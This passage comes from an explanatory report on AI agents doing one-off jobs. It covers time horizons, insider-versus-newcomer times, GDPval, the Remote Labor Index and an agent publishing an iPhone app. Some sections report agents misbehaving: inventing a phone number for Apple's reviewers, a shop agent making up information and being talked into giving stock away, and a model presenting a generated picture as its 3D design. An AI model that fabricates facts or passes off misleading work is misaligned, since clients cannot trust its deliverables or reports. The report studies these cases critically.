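The missing human scores are a bigger problem, because without them nobody can tell whether agents fall further behind people on setup than on run work. None of these benchmarks timed skilled people installing the same projects without AI and under the same limits as the agents. The DeployBench researchers got all 51 projects running, but that is not a human success rate because they had excluded any project they could not reproduce.

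Newer models are also doing better in absolute terms. When Ding and colleagues tried Claude Opus 5 on 12 of their deployment tasks in July 2026, it solved 11. It failed the other because the task description left out a step in the grading.

### What these tests leave out

Even the tests that start from a bare machine include little of the setup that depends on other people. DeployBench included only projects whose code and other required resources were public. When Li and colleagues analysed why HerAgent failed, they excluded 115 of 1,019 failed runs because the causes were outside the agent's control. These causes included network faults, full disks, and missing passwords or other credentials. Excluding such runs is reasonable in a study of installation skill, but users still don't get working software when their agent lacks a password it needs.

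The tests also fix the goal in advance. An agent may have to infer the details from a paper or instructions, but it never has to ask a client which version of a service they want, or wait for an administrator to approve an account. In the accounting example, the bookkeeper spent hardly any of the 14 hours of setup installing software.

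## How much does missing background knowledge slow people and agents?

Much of the setup in a one-off job is learning what other people already know. In the accounts example, the firm's bookkeeper knows whether anyone has renamed a system account, while an outside bookkeeper has to ask or go through the old books. METR has compared people with and without the relevant background, but only on a handful of tasks.

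### The same fixes by insiders and outsiders

The comparison comes from *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), the paper that introduced the time horizon. It describes how context helps a maintainer fix a bug. The maintainer may guess the cause from earlier bugs, know where in the code to look, and know whether the organisation would prefer a quick patch or a thorough repair.

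The paper's main results come from tasks that need little background knowledge. To see how those results might carry over to ordinary work, the researchers took five recent issues from one of METR's own repositories and split one that contained two unrelated pieces of work, which gave them six tasks. They recorded how long the repository's maintainers took, and they have contractors' times for four of the six. The maintainers then graded solutions as they would a colleague's pull request: 1 if they could merge it as it was, 0.75 if it had small blemishes, 0.25 if it needed changes first, and 0 if it needed a fundamental rewrite.

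| Task | Maintainer (minutes) | Contractor (minutes) | Contractor's score | Ratio | Extra minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Issue 1 | 5 | 81 | 1 | 16.2 | 76 |
| Issue 8 | 20 | 113 | 0.25 | 5.7 | 93 |
| Issue 9, second part | 5 | 69 | 1 | 13.8 | 64 |
| Issue 11 | 5 | 93 | 0.75 | 18.6 | 88 |

Kwa and colleagues summarise the difference as 5 to 18 times. (The contractor on issue 9 worked on a slightly different version of the task.)

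Apart from its title, the description of issue 8 is one sentence: "Currently the hierarchical bootstrapping does not reweight runs." Bootstrapping means repeating a calculation on many random resamples of the data to see how much the result varies. To act on that sentence, a programmer has to know or work out which weights METR uses, where the code applies them and what a correct result would look like. A maintainer who already knew this took 20 minutes. The contractor took almost two hours, and the solution still needed changes before anyone could merge it, so the ratio of 5.7 at the low end of the range understates the gap.

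The researchers also gave the tasks to three AI models from 2024. All three scored zero on issue 8 and on the two tasks without a contractor's time. Their average scores on the other three, each of which took a maintainer five minutes, were as follows:

| Model | Time horizon | Issue 1 | Issue 9, second part | Issue 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9 minutes | 0.35 | 0 | 0.02 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New) | 29 minutes | 0.45 | 1 | 0 |
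| o1 | 39 minutes | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0 |

The models' results fit the contractors' times better than the maintainers' times. Judging by the contractors' times, all over an hour, the models should have failed more often than not, and Kwa and colleagues found the results reasonably consistent with those times. The fit is loose, since o1 did well on two of the three tasks. Judging by the maintainers' five minutes, which is well within all three models' horizons, the models should usually have succeeded. But no model completed issue 11 in about 30 attempts, although it only required simple comments in ten Python files.

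Contractors often didn't know the tools or techniques, and asked themselves things like "what is bootstrapping again?" Agents knew the tools but struggled with the larger context of a real codebase. The time a contractor takes on a task may therefore predict an agent's chance of success without explaining why the agent fails.

For one-off work, a time horizon based on newcomers' times is a fair comparison if the firm would otherwise hire a contractor who has never seen its systems. But it makes the agent look far more useful than it is when a long-serving employee could do the job instead.

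Insiders also check results faster and more consistently. Maintainers took 3.5 minutes on average to grade a solution, while contractors took 8. Maintainers' grades correlated with each other at 88 to 91 per cent, compared with 50 to 60 per cent for contractors' grades. A maintainer who spends 3.5 minutes checking an agent's work on a five-minute fix saves at most a minute and a half.

### What a two-hour horizon means to an insider

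The best model in the paper, OpenAI's o3, had a time horizon of about 110 minutes. Suppose an agent has a horizon of two hours in contractors' time. We can convert that to a maintainer's time by dividing by a number between 5 and 18. By this conversion, the agent has an even chance of finishing a job that would take a maintainer somewhere between about 7 and 24 minutes.

Horizons have since grown to as much as 27 hours for public models, according to *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The same division probably doesn't work for jobs that long. The contractors' ratios varied by a factor of more than three, but the extra time they needed ranged only from 64 to 93 minutes, with an average of 80. We would expect this if newcomers mostly spend a fixed amount of time acquiring background knowledge before they start on the fix.

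The choice between dividing and subtracting makes little difference for short jobs and an enormous difference for long ones:

| Outsider's time | Insider's time, dividing by 18 | Insider's time, dividing by 5 | Insider's time, subtracting 80 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 7 minutes | 24 minutes | 40 minutes |
| 8 hours | 27 minutes | 1 hour 36 minutes | 6 hours 40 minutes |
| 20 hours | 1 hour 7 minutes | 4 hours | 18 hours 40 minutes |

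There is a little evidence for subtracting a fixed setup time from newcomers' results. The people who rated the SWE-bench Verified tasks estimated how long each fix would take an engineer who had already spent a few hours with the code. Kwa and colleagues had contractors without that preparation do six of the tasks. Four tasks rated at under 15 minutes took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes, a geometric mean of 33, compared with METR's working estimate of about 4. Two tasks rated at one to four hours took between two and three hours each. The newcomers therefore took roughly eight times as long as estimated on the short tasks, but hardly longer than estimated on the long ones.

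But 80 minutes can't be right for every job, because larger jobs usually need more background. Junior software engineers often take weeks to start contributing, and learning how a firm keeps its books surely takes longer than learning why a script can't save a chart. The conversion for a 20-hour job probably lies between the last two columns, but that range is too wide to be very useful.

If the extra time is mostly fixed, a contractor's disadvantage shrinks with repetition. In the setup model, S would be 80 minutes and v would be 5 minutes for the smallest fixes. A contractor would need 85 minutes for one fix, 17 times as long as a maintainer. Ten fixes in the same repository would take the contractor 130 minutes, 2.6 times as long as a maintainer, if what they learned on the first fix covered the other nine. METR's contractors were in the position of someone doing a one-off job, so the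 ratios are a poor guide to freelancers who work for the same client every month.

The sample allows only a rough conversion because it has just four contractor times, all from one repository, and none of the four fixes took a maintainer more than 20 minutes. The contractors and maintainers may also have differed in skill, not only in background. Someone who has never used the project's data tools lacks general knowledge that another outsider might have, and the comparison doesn't separate that gap from missing knowledge of the project itself.

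### How reliable are the human times?

Every time horizon depends on measurements of how long people take to complete tasks. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that about four people typically attempted each of the 228 tasks in METR's current set. For 29 per cent of the tasks, METR used an expert's estimate because it had no valid human times, often because too few people succeeded.

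The blog post *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, November 2026) tested how much errors in these times matter. It assumed that every human time was wrong in the same direction, by about as much as one person typically differs from another. Horizons then moved up or down by a factor of 2.3, so a two-hour horizon could really be 52 minutes or 4.6 hours. Counting people's failed attempts as evidence that a task takes longer raised horizons by 28 to 47 per cent.

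The doubling time, which is how long it takes for horizons to double, changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis. This makes sense because overestimating all human times by a factor of two would also double every model's horizon, leaving the growth rate the same. Missing context could shift horizons by more than a factor of 2.3 without changing the growth rate, as long as it multiplied all times equally.

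If learning the background adds a fixed amount of time, though, it lengthens short tasks proportionally more than long ones. If it adds 80 minutes, a horizon that doubles from two hours to four in outsiders' time quadruples in insiders' time, from 40 minutes to 2 hours 40 minutes. Something like this seems to have happened with SWE-bench Verified, whose time estimates assume some familiarity with the code. On those estimates, horizons doubled about every 70 days, compared with 143 days for 2024 models on METR's own tasks. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the estimates for the easiest tasks were too low for newcomers, which would have made the early models look worse than they were and progress look faster.

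A similar problem would arise if METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people, but ErnestScribbler could not test whether it did. The times for long tasks would then be too short relative to the others, and the doubling time could change.

The human times for short tasks also include some setup. Kwa and colleagues watched recordings of 50 attempts. On tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people spent between a quarter and three-quarters of the time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. Although METR designed the tasks to need little context, people also spent over a quarter of their time reminding themselves of relevant facts, such as how to forward a network port. For its shortest tasks, which take seconds, METR excluded this setup time by starting the clock only after people had read the general instructions.

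That overhead might help explain why Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks between about 2 and 30 minutes long were almost equally difficult for AI models, while difficulty rose steadily with length elsewhere. If a 10-minute task consists of 6 minutes of reading and 4 minutes of work, its length is a poor guide to the work involved. They conclude that going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The maintainers' times in the contractor comparison all fall in the range where difficulty is nearly flat, which is another reason not to rely much on a conversion to insiders' minutes.

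Statistical choices add further uncertainty. In a March 2026 note on modelling assumptions, METR (2026) reported that correcting one mistake had lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20 per cent. In a January note on the limitations of time horizons, METR (2026) estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. METR also listed in that note the difference between low-context and high-context tasks among the ways its tests differ from real work, and warned that a horizon of a given length does not mean people can delegate all shorter tasks to an agent.

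### Messy tasks

Missing background is one of several things that can make real work harder than a test. Kwa and colleagues listed 16 "messiness" factors that they expected to be common in real work and difficult for agents. Raters marked each factor as present or absent in METR's longer tasks, and each task's messiness score was the number of factors present. The table groups the factors by the kind of difficulty they cause.

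| Difficulty | Factors |
|---|---|
| Unclear goal | Unstated scoring rules; a purpose the agent has to infer; no fully automatic scoring; no way to check an answer along the way |
| Missing information | Facts the agent has to find out; an unusual situation; effects that may or may not come from the agent's own actions |
| Costly mistakes | A limited resource; no easy way to start again; early mistakes that can't be undone; opponents who exploit weaknesses |
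| Moving parts | Surroundings that change by themselves; several processes to coordinate at once |
| Other | A real-life source; a need for the agent to modify itself or its tools; a need for it to improve its general ability |

METR's tasks had an average messiness score of 3.2, and none scored above 8. Writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. Among tasks that take people equally long, each extra point lowered agents' success rate by about 8 percentage points. This trend can't be reliably extended to the research paper, because METR tested no tasks that messy and the predicted drop from an average task to one scoring 15 would be 96 percentage points.

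Messiness lowered agents' success rates, but agents improved at a similar rate on messy and tidy tasks, at least up to a messiness score of 8. On tasks that take people less than an hour, success rates rose by about 40 percentage points between January 2023 and May 2025 in both the messier and the less messy half. METR chose the messiness factors partly because they seemed hard for the models of the time, so messiness may lower success rates less for later models.

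The score is also a poor measure of context specifically. A chess match against a strong opponent would get points for serious mistakes even though the player knows all the rules. Issue 11, which involves simple comments in ten files, would probably get few points. Only the first two rows of the table are closely related to finding out what a job requires.

One small experiment removed information from a METR task. In the original task, an agent has to answer a question from a collection of papers, and the instructions name the paper as "the AR report". The researchers made a harder version in which the instructions did not identify the paper, the folders had random numbers as names, and the files had names like "final". People took 53 minutes on this version instead of 24, but o1's success rate rose from 34 to 50 per cent.

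The name misled o1 because the report was actually called "ARA report". When o1 searched for "AR report", it found nothing and often guessed. Without the name, it searched more widely and found the right file more often. This was a single task with about a hundred agent runs in total, but the result suggests that missing information may not harm agents in the same way as it harms people.

### Developers who already know the code

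In 2025 METR ran a trial with 16 experienced developers working on 246 issues in their own repositories. METR chose at random which issues they could use AI tools on. The developers already knew the code well, and AI seemed to slow them down. They took about 19 per cent longer on issues where they could use it.

That estimate is uncertain. *Counting the Bandages* (2026), a study of how researchers measure the time AI saves, reanalysed METR's data. It gives METR's 95 per cent interval as 1.6 to 39 per cent longer. With a method designed for small samples, the interval runs from 0.2 per cent shorter to 41.6 per cent longer, which just includes no effect. METR had also reported an estimate of 34 per cent without statistical adjustments.

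One explanation for a slowdown is that the developers knew things the AI did not, and had to explain them or repair the results. There is weak evidence for this in the time developers spent on fixes after a reviewer sent the work back, which was about 5 minutes more per issue when AI was allowed. But the interval, from about half a minute less to 12 minutes more, again includes no effect, and careless work would produce the same pattern. The trial also had no newcomers to the code. To isolate the effect of context, METR would have needed to test whether AI helped newcomers more than it helped insiders on the same issues.

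METR began a follow-up in late 2025 and reported it in 2026. Nine developers from the first trial returned, and this time they were faster with AI. *Counting the Bandages* estimates that AI reduced their time by 18 per cent when averaging the proportional change across issues, which counts short and long issues equally, and by 25 per cent when comparing average times, which gives long issues more weight.

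If both trials were right, the 100-minute job went from 119 minutes with AI to 82 or less in under a year. The developers still knew their code, so better tools or more practice with them would be the natural explanation. But nine people is a very small sample, and METR warns that selection may have made the people and jobs in the data atypical. If developers left out the jobs they would hate to do without AI, the trial would miss many of the jobs on which AI saves the most time and so underestimate the savings. If the developers who came back were the keenest users of AI, it could overestimate them. *Counting the Bandages* seems right to draw no conclusion from the follow-up beyond the gap between the two methods.

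### When the prompt leaves things out

Missing context mainly makes agents fail rather than take longer, because they usually work much faster than people. OpenAI tested this with *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of office work. Professionals with an average of 14 years of experience turned their own past work into 1,320 tasks across 44 occupations. Each task consists of a request, often with reference files, and the finished product. Other experts in the occupation compare an AI model's product with the professional's without being told which is which.

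Each prompt contains the full context of its task. At least three people reviewed each task, and one checked that someone else in the occupation could complete it with the information provided. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that in real life, working out the context and deciding what to do often takes effort. They also left out tasks that require a lot of unwritten knowledge or communication between people.

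GDPval also tested GPT-5 with less help, using shorter prompts for an earlier version of its 220-task public subset. These prompts were on average 42 per cent as long as the originals. They left out where in the files to find particular data, how to approach the problem and exactly how to format the result. Expert graders judged GPT-5's work on these prompts to be worse, and the model had particular trouble working out the context.

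Missing knowledge may explain only part of that drop. Graders in GDPval consider style and format as well as accuracy, so a model could lose a comparison because it produced a sensible report in a layout nobody had asked for. The files also still contained the data, so GPT-5 had to find the right figures, which is easier than discovering that a client never recorded them. GDPval reports no attempts by people to work from the short prompts. An accountant from another firm might also have done worse with them, so the experiment shows that context matters to agents, but not that it matters more to them than to human newcomers.

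There is some evidence that the full prompts are realistic. Experts rated 89 per cent of the tasks as well specified, meaning the instructions were about as clear and detailed as they would expect at work, and only 3 per cent as overspecified. But someone still has to spend time writing realistic instructions, and that work is part of the setup.

GDPval's own figures show how much that time matters. Patwardhan and colleagues estimate the time a professional needs when a model tries the task first:

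T = M + R + (1 − w) × H

Professionals took an average of 404 minutes to do a task alone and 109 minutes to review the model's result. GPT-5 took about 4.5 minutes per task, and graders preferred its work on 39 per cent of tasks. If a professional reviews GPT-5's result first and does the task alone in the other 61 per cent of cases, the average time is 360 minutes, a saving of 44 minutes per task.

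The formula leaves out the time spent writing the prompt. If the professional needs more than 44 minutes to collect the files and write down what the model has to know, beyond what the job would have required anyway, using the model no longer saves time. With a better model that had a win rate of 80 per cent and the same review time, T would be 194 minutes, and the professional could spend up to three and a half hours on this extra preparation and still break even.

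### Looking for information and asking for it

A good newcomer who is given little background reads the files and asks questions. The models in METR's 2025 paper were poor at reading the files. In one task, the instructions mentioned a local document that explained a programming interface. Agents typically guessed the commands first and opened the document only after an error. Kwa and colleagues also sorted 32 of o1's failures by cause. In 16 of them, the model had given up or submitted an unchecked answer too early, often before looking at all the code or information it needed.

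Some newer models search far more readily, but Kimi K3 seldom searched the messages in the revised APEX-Agents benchmark, although it did much better when it searched them. Some of that advantage may come from the tasks, because a model might search mainly when the instructions hint at a message.

Neither GDPval nor METR's time-horizon tasks test the second skill. In GDPval, the model gets one prompt and submits one result, and METR notes that none of its tasks involve several rounds of interaction with a person. An agent that stopped to ask which accounts to move would get no credit in such a test, although for a real client that question might be the most useful thing it did. The tests may therefore underrate an agent that asks good questions. They also leave out the time an insider would spend answering them.

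### Knowledge that nobody has written down

Searching helps only if the information exists somewhere. The research group Epoch AI uses email as an example. Most emails take less than an hour to write, and the best models already had time horizons of about an hour when the group made the argument, yet people still wrote their own emails. Epoch AI's article goes through some recent messages and lists what an AI model would have lacked to answer them.

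| Email received | What the model lacks |
|---|---|
| A possible job and an invitation to talk | Whether the recipient is interested; the recipient's schedule |
| A follow-up to a conversation about a project | What the two people said |
| A request for feedback on some work | Expertise in the specific topic |
| A request for advice about working in the field | What the work is like; how Epoch AI operates internally |

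Connecting the agent to the records could supply the missing background. Epoch AI accepts this for the schedule, which a user can share in a minute. The earlier results with supplied files in SWE-bench and with notes from past installations also support it. Lack of expertise may be less of an obstacle now than when Epoch AI wrote, because models have improved much since then.

Records help less with the second email. An agent could know what two people agreed about a project over lunch only if somebody had recorded or summarised the conversation. A firm could record everything, but Epoch AI points out that this would raise security and privacy problems and require people to accept having much of their daily lives recorded. The reply to the job offer depends on a decision that the recipient may not have made yet. The agent can ask, but writing the reply is easy once the recipient has decided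 and said so.

The accounts example contains all of these cases. An agent with access to the old books could find a renamed account by comparing the list with the program's standard one. It could learn why somebody renamed it only if there was a note or an email about it, or if that person still worked there and had time to answer. If the owner has never considered whether to pay for moving the older years, the agent has no record to search.

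## How well do agents do real one-off jobs?

Tests of software installation or missing background each cover one part of a job, but a client wants to know whether an agent can deliver the finished work. To test this, one group of researchers gave agents hundreds of jobs that freelancers had already completed. Others gave agents a single long job, often in the real world, and closely tracked their work.

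### Freelance projects

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark made mostly from work that clients had paid for. The researchers recruited 358 freelancers on Upwork, a website for hiring remote workers, and bought 550 of their past projects for an average of $41 each. After adding some projects from other sources and removing unsuitable ones, they had 240.

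Each project has a brief, a folder of input files and the work the professional delivered. One client wanted five short animations of a new pair of earbuds, and another wanted an interactive map of the world's happiest countries. The professionals took a median of 11.5 hours per project, and a few very long projects raised the average to 28.9 hours. The median price was $200.

Three human raters judge each project. Each reads the brief, compares the agent's work with the professional's, and decides whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's version as the commissioned work. The automation rate is the share of projects on which the raters vote that the agent's work is at least as good as the professional's.

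In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, had an automation rate of 2.5 per cent on the index, which the Center for AI Safety developed with the company Scale AI. By mid-2026 Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8 per cent, according to the center's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* presented a stronger model in November 2026, and the benchmark table in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* puts it at 41.3 per cent.

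| Results published | Agent or model | Automation rate | Projects, out of 240 |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% | 6 |
| Mid-2026 | GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 15 |
| Mid-2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 20 |
| Mid-2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 17.9% | 43 |
| November 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 20.8% | 50 |
| November 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.3% | 51 |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | 99 |

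With 240 projects, the margin of error on the last figure is about 6 percentage points either way, so Claude Fable 5.2's lead is far too large to be due to chance. The one-project difference between GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 is too small to show which is better.

Better models explain only part of the rise, because evaluators also gave agents more time, money and tools in the later tests. In 2025 an attempt cost $2.34 on average, and one of the scaffolds stopped after an hour by default. For the mid-2026 tests, the Center for AI Safety gave agents up to 24 hours, a graphics processor where the task needed one, and a budget of $50, or $150 for Claude Fable 5. It installed more than 30 professional applications, from 3D modelling to music notation. It also added a second agent to criticise each draft as a demanding client might, and the first agent revised its work until the critic approved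 it or the budget ran out.

The center reports that the critic improved results, but the published scores don't separate the effect of the new arrangements from the effect of the new models. The increase from Claude Fable 5.1 to 5.2 is easier to attribute to the model, since both figures come from the same table.

Under the larger budgets, an attempt that used the full $150 would cost a client three-quarters of the median freelancer's price, whether or not the result was any good. In 2025 the agents succeeded mostly on cheaper projects. Manus completed 2.5 per cent of all the projects, but those made up only 1.2 per cent of the total value.

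### Varied jobs with the setup already done

The projects are one-off in that each client wanted something particular, but someone had done nearly all the setup before an agent received them.

| Part of the setup | Who did it |
|---|---|
| Specifying the job | The client and the freelancer; the researchers then put each brief under standard headings |
| Gathering context | The freelancer, who supplied the input files and anything the researchers found missing |
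| Getting access | Nobody, because the researchers excluded work on clients' live services |
| Configuring tools | The evaluators |

One project asks for three bathroom designs and six furniture layouts for the rest of the apartment. The agent receives an official floor plan, photographs of the bathroom and additional measurements. The brief identifies the kitchen and the veranda by room number, mentions a door between the veranda and the living room, and gives the minimum size of each picture in pixels. Somebody had already measured the rooms, taken the photographs and decided how many designs the client wanted. A designer who got a phone call from the apartment's owner would have to do that work first.

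Mazeika and colleagues required each brief and its files to contain all the information needed for the job. They excluded work that requires a team or contact with the client, and work whose results take time to show, such as improving a website's position in search results. The standard prompt told agents not to ask questions, so, as in GDPval, agents get no credit for asking good ones. The researchers warn that an agent with a perfect score might still do worse than people on the excluded work.

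The freelancers supplied the briefs along with the finished work, so some briefs may include details that the client settled only after the job began. The researchers tried to limit this by staying close to the client's original wording where they could. In a few projects, the freelancer had added features that weren't in the brief, and the researchers told raters to ignore those features.

The index is therefore better evidence of how agents handle variety than of how they handle setup. It covers 23 of Upwork's 64 categories of work, so in Upton's terms it tests an agent's range. In 2025, agents succeeded mainly at audio editing, image generation, report writing and coding interactive charts. They did much worse at architecture and game development, partly because they could not check their own work by looking at it or playing it.

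How long a project took the professional was a poor guide to whether an agent could do it. In the mid-2026 results, success rates did not fall as human time rose, and if anything they rose slightly. The Center for AI Safety gives the example that models still could not transcribe music, which is quick for a skilled person, but finished some coding and digital art in minutes that would take a person hours. A client therefore can't predict whether a model will succeed by comparing its time horizon with the 11.5 hours of the median project.

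The failures in 2025 also came mostly from the main work. In about 400 evaluations, 46 per cent of the agents' deliverables were of poor quality, 36 per cent were incomplete and 15 per cent were inconsistent, for example because a house looked different from one picture to the next. Corrupt or unusable files affected 18 per cent, and the cause may have been misconfigured tools. Some deliverables had several of these faults. The low scores of 2025 and the much higher scores of 2026 are therefore hardly any evidence of how good agents were at setup in either year.

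The researchers left out content writing and related categories because AI models could already do many of those projects. That made the index harder, while leaving out client meetings and live systems made it easier. A random sample of Upwork jobs would have included some of both. Nobody has measured which omission affected the results more.

### What the scores are worth to a client

GDPval's formula gives a rough estimate of how long a client can spend on preparation before using an agent stops saving time. On a project of median length, an agent that succeeds 41.3 per cent of the time saves an average of 4.75 hours of professional work. Raters took 11.4 minutes on average to judge a deliverable in 2025, which leaves about four and a half hours for any extra work on the brief and files.

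The review time in this calculation is probably too low. The raters had the professional's version next to the agent's, while a client has nothing to compare it with. Agents' mistakes in 2025 were also often obvious, such as an 8-second video instead of an 8-minute one.

Later mistakes can be harder to see. For the bathroom project, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture of the redesigned room, but it had made the picture with an image generator. The 3D model that the picture was supposed to show was crude and malformed. A client who looked only at the picture would have accepted it, because the problem was visible only when the 3D file was opened in the right program. If a proper review took two hours, the time saved on the median project would drop to 2.75 hours.

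Handing the review to another model didn't work either. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge that opened both deliverables in real applications, and tuned it to agree with human raters on earlier models. On the newer ones it was far too generous:

| Model | Human raters | Automated judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 18.8% |

The judge ranked the models in roughly the right order, so it may help a developer check whether a new version is better. It did badly at determining whether a given deliverable was acceptable, which is what a client with one project needs to know.

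### What makes an evaluation open-world?

The index had to exclude work with live systems and other people because a benchmark needs tasks that evaluators can repeat and compare. An open-world evaluation gives up much of that control. Kapoor and colleagues define it as running agents on a small number of long tasks in real-world settings, and assessing the results by analysing closely what the agents did. They give five criteria:

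- The agent works in a real setting, such as a live website, instead of a sealed test environment.
- The task would take a person days or weeks.
- There is only one task, or a small set.
- People may step in when the agent meets an obstacle.
- Evaluators rely mainly on the logs, which record the agent's actions, instead of an average score.

An evaluation doesn't have to meet all five. The researchers include a project in which Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic had Claude agents write a C compiler, a program that turns C code into instructions a computer can run. The agents worked in a sealed environment, but the project was a single long task and people assessed the result in detail.

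Most benchmarks estimate an agent's average success rate, whereas an open-world evaluation is meant to show the most an agent can achieve with enough money and some help. If an agent can do something expensively today, many people may soon be able to do it cheaply, so these results can give companies and governments that might be affected time to prepare.

### CRUX #1: an agent publishes an iPhone app

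Kapoor and colleagues started a project called CRUX (Collaborative Research for Updating AI eXpectations) to run such evaluations regularly. In the first, in 2026, an agent had to develop a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. The researchers kept the app simple because they were less interested in the code than in the other work of publishing an app. A developer has to obtain signing certificates, post a privacy policy on a web page, prepare screenshots, answer Apple's compliance questions and pass a review by Apple's staff.

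For someone who just wants to write an app, these steps are setup, and coding benchmarks usually leave them out. But the researchers did other setup themselves before the test began. They configured a virtual Mac that the agent could fully control, created email and GitHub accounts for it, gave it access to an Apple developer account, and set up logging. All this took an estimated eight person-hours and about $50 in model costs.

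The agent was Claude Opus 4.6 in OpenClaw, a scaffold designed for long-running work. The researchers first did two dry runs without contacting Apple and fixed the faults they found in the scaffold. They told the agent that this was an evaluation and that they would count unnecessary requests for help. They feared that without this explanation, it might avoid asking for help even where asking was appropriate, as with a CAPTCHA.

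The agent needed 45 minutes to write an app for breathing exercises, publish the privacy policy, complete the forms and submit everything for review. This cost about $25. Apple then took ten days to approve the app.

People stepped in five times. Only one intervention was avoidable, and it happened because the agent could not find the login details the researchers had already given it. The other four came from Apple's requirements or faults in the evaluation. For example, Apple deliberately prevents software from approving certain security prompts, so a person had to help with the login. The scaffold also crashed once, and somebody had to restart it.

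The agent also invented the phone number that Apple requests for its reviewers, instead of asking for a real one. The researchers suspect that knowing about the evaluation may have encouraged the agent to do this. Nobody noticed at the time, and Apple approved the app. The app works well except for a sound switch that does nothing, and one of its store screenshots has visible formatting errors.

The agent wrote and submitted a working app in less than an hour, but it lost track of a password and made up a fact that its client could have supplied in seconds. Both mistakes involved access and context rather than programming. One run is too little to show a pattern, but this one fits the suspicion that automated grading trains agents less well for handling access and context than for writing code.

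Apple's reviewers raised no objections, so the run did not test how the agent would deal with a rejection. In many one-off jobs, the difficult part begins when an official or a client says that something is wrong.

### What the first app cost

The whole run cost about $1,000, nearly all of it spent checking whether Apple had finished its review. The researchers had the agent check every five minutes for ten days, which comes to about 2,900 checks at roughly 34 cents each. OpenClaw's default of one check every half hour would have meant a sixth as many. At first the checks cost $35 an hour. The agent then began handing them to subagents that did not have to read the entire history, and the cost fell to $3 an hour. The researchers had deliberately chosen a generous budget, so the total is a poor guide to what a careful user would pay.

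Leaving out the status checks makes the cost of setup easier to see. If the researchers' time is worth $75 an hour, an assumed rate, eight hours cost $600 and the setup comes to $650. The agent's work on each app costs $25. By the formula for average cost per unit, the setup share depends heavily on how many apps come out of the same arrangement:

| Apps | Setup per app | Agent's work per app | Total per app | Setup share |
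|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $650.00 | $25 | $675.00 | 96% |
| 10 | $65.00 | $25 | $90.00 | 72% |
| 100 | $6.50 | $25 | $31.50 | 21% |
| 1,000 | $0.65 | $25 | $25.65 | 3% |

Some of the eight hours of setup went on logging that an ordinary user would not need. Even if logging took half that time, the remaining setup would still be 93 per cent of the work for a single app, but only 12 per cent of the work for a hundred apps.

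The table also assumes that further apps need no human time. But Apple's rules required a person to approve publication, and somebody has to deal with the security prompts. If this took 15 minutes per app, each app after setup would cost about $44 instead of $25. The extra time would make little difference to the cost of the first app, but would raise the cost of the hundredth by more than half.

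The setup cost matters much less to a spammer than to a small firm. A spammer who wants to flood the store pays it once and spreads it over many apps. Kapoor and colleagues took the risk of such spam seriously enough to warn Apple four weeks before they published. A small firm that wants one app has to pay the full setup cost itself, unless it can find someone who has already configured an agent for this purpose.

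The agent may still be a good choice for the firm. A developer would also need time, and $675 pays for nine hours at the same hourly rate. If a developer needed more than nine hours to prepare, write and submit the app, the agent would be cheaper even for the first one. CRUX #1 has no human comparison, so it doesn't show whether a developer would need that long. A professional who publishes apps regularly already has the accounts and certificates, and might finish such a simple app well within nine hours.

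### Who did the setup in other trials?

Other open-world evaluations also depended on preparation by people, though the kind varied. In February 2026 Anson Ho, a researcher at Epoch AI, tried to get Claude Code and ChatGPT Atlas to do three tasks from the group's own work. The tasks were to rebuild the web interface of an economic model with 40 parameters, write an article in Epoch AI's style on the previous year's AI progress, and move an article from Google Docs to the group's website and newsletter.

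Formatting and invented facts were the persistent problems. The third task resembles a small version of the accounts example, because the content already exists and the agent has to get it into another system correctly. An insider chose the tasks and could recognise a good result. A firm without such a person would have had to work out Epoch AI's style before it could tell that an agent had got it wrong.

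In the same month, an engineer at Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, used Claude to rebuild Next.js, a popular framework for making websites, on top of another tool, Vite. The company reported model costs of $1,100 and said the new version covered 94 per cent of the original. Later analyses found persistent security weaknesses and noted that the project relied heavily on tests and infrastructure that people had already built for Next.js and Vite.

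Those tests provided two kinds of setup, a detailed specification of what the new software had to do and a way for the agent to check its work after every change. Other people put years of work into them, and the $1,100 doesn't include any of it. A program that has never existed before has no such tests, so the $1,100 is a poor guide to what a new design would cost.

Shops run by Claude come closer to testing how an agent works without a complete specification. In 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, put an agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet in charge of a small automated store in Anthropic's office. For several weeks it managed the stock, set prices and dealt with customers. It lost nearly all its revenue because it planned poorly, made up information and gave excessive discounts. A later version with newer models reported a profit every week, but journalists at the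 *Wall Street Journal* persuaded it to give everything away.

In these first two phases, people had chosen the business and the agent mainly had to run it. This was more repeated work than one-off work, since selling the hundredth can of drink is much like selling the first. The third phase moved more of the setup to the agent. Andon Labs gave an agent called Luna a three-year lease on a shop in San Francisco and told it to make a profit. Luna had to design the brand, choose the products and hire human employees. People still provided the lease, but deciding what kind of shop to open is much closer to a new business owner's work than answering customers in an office is.

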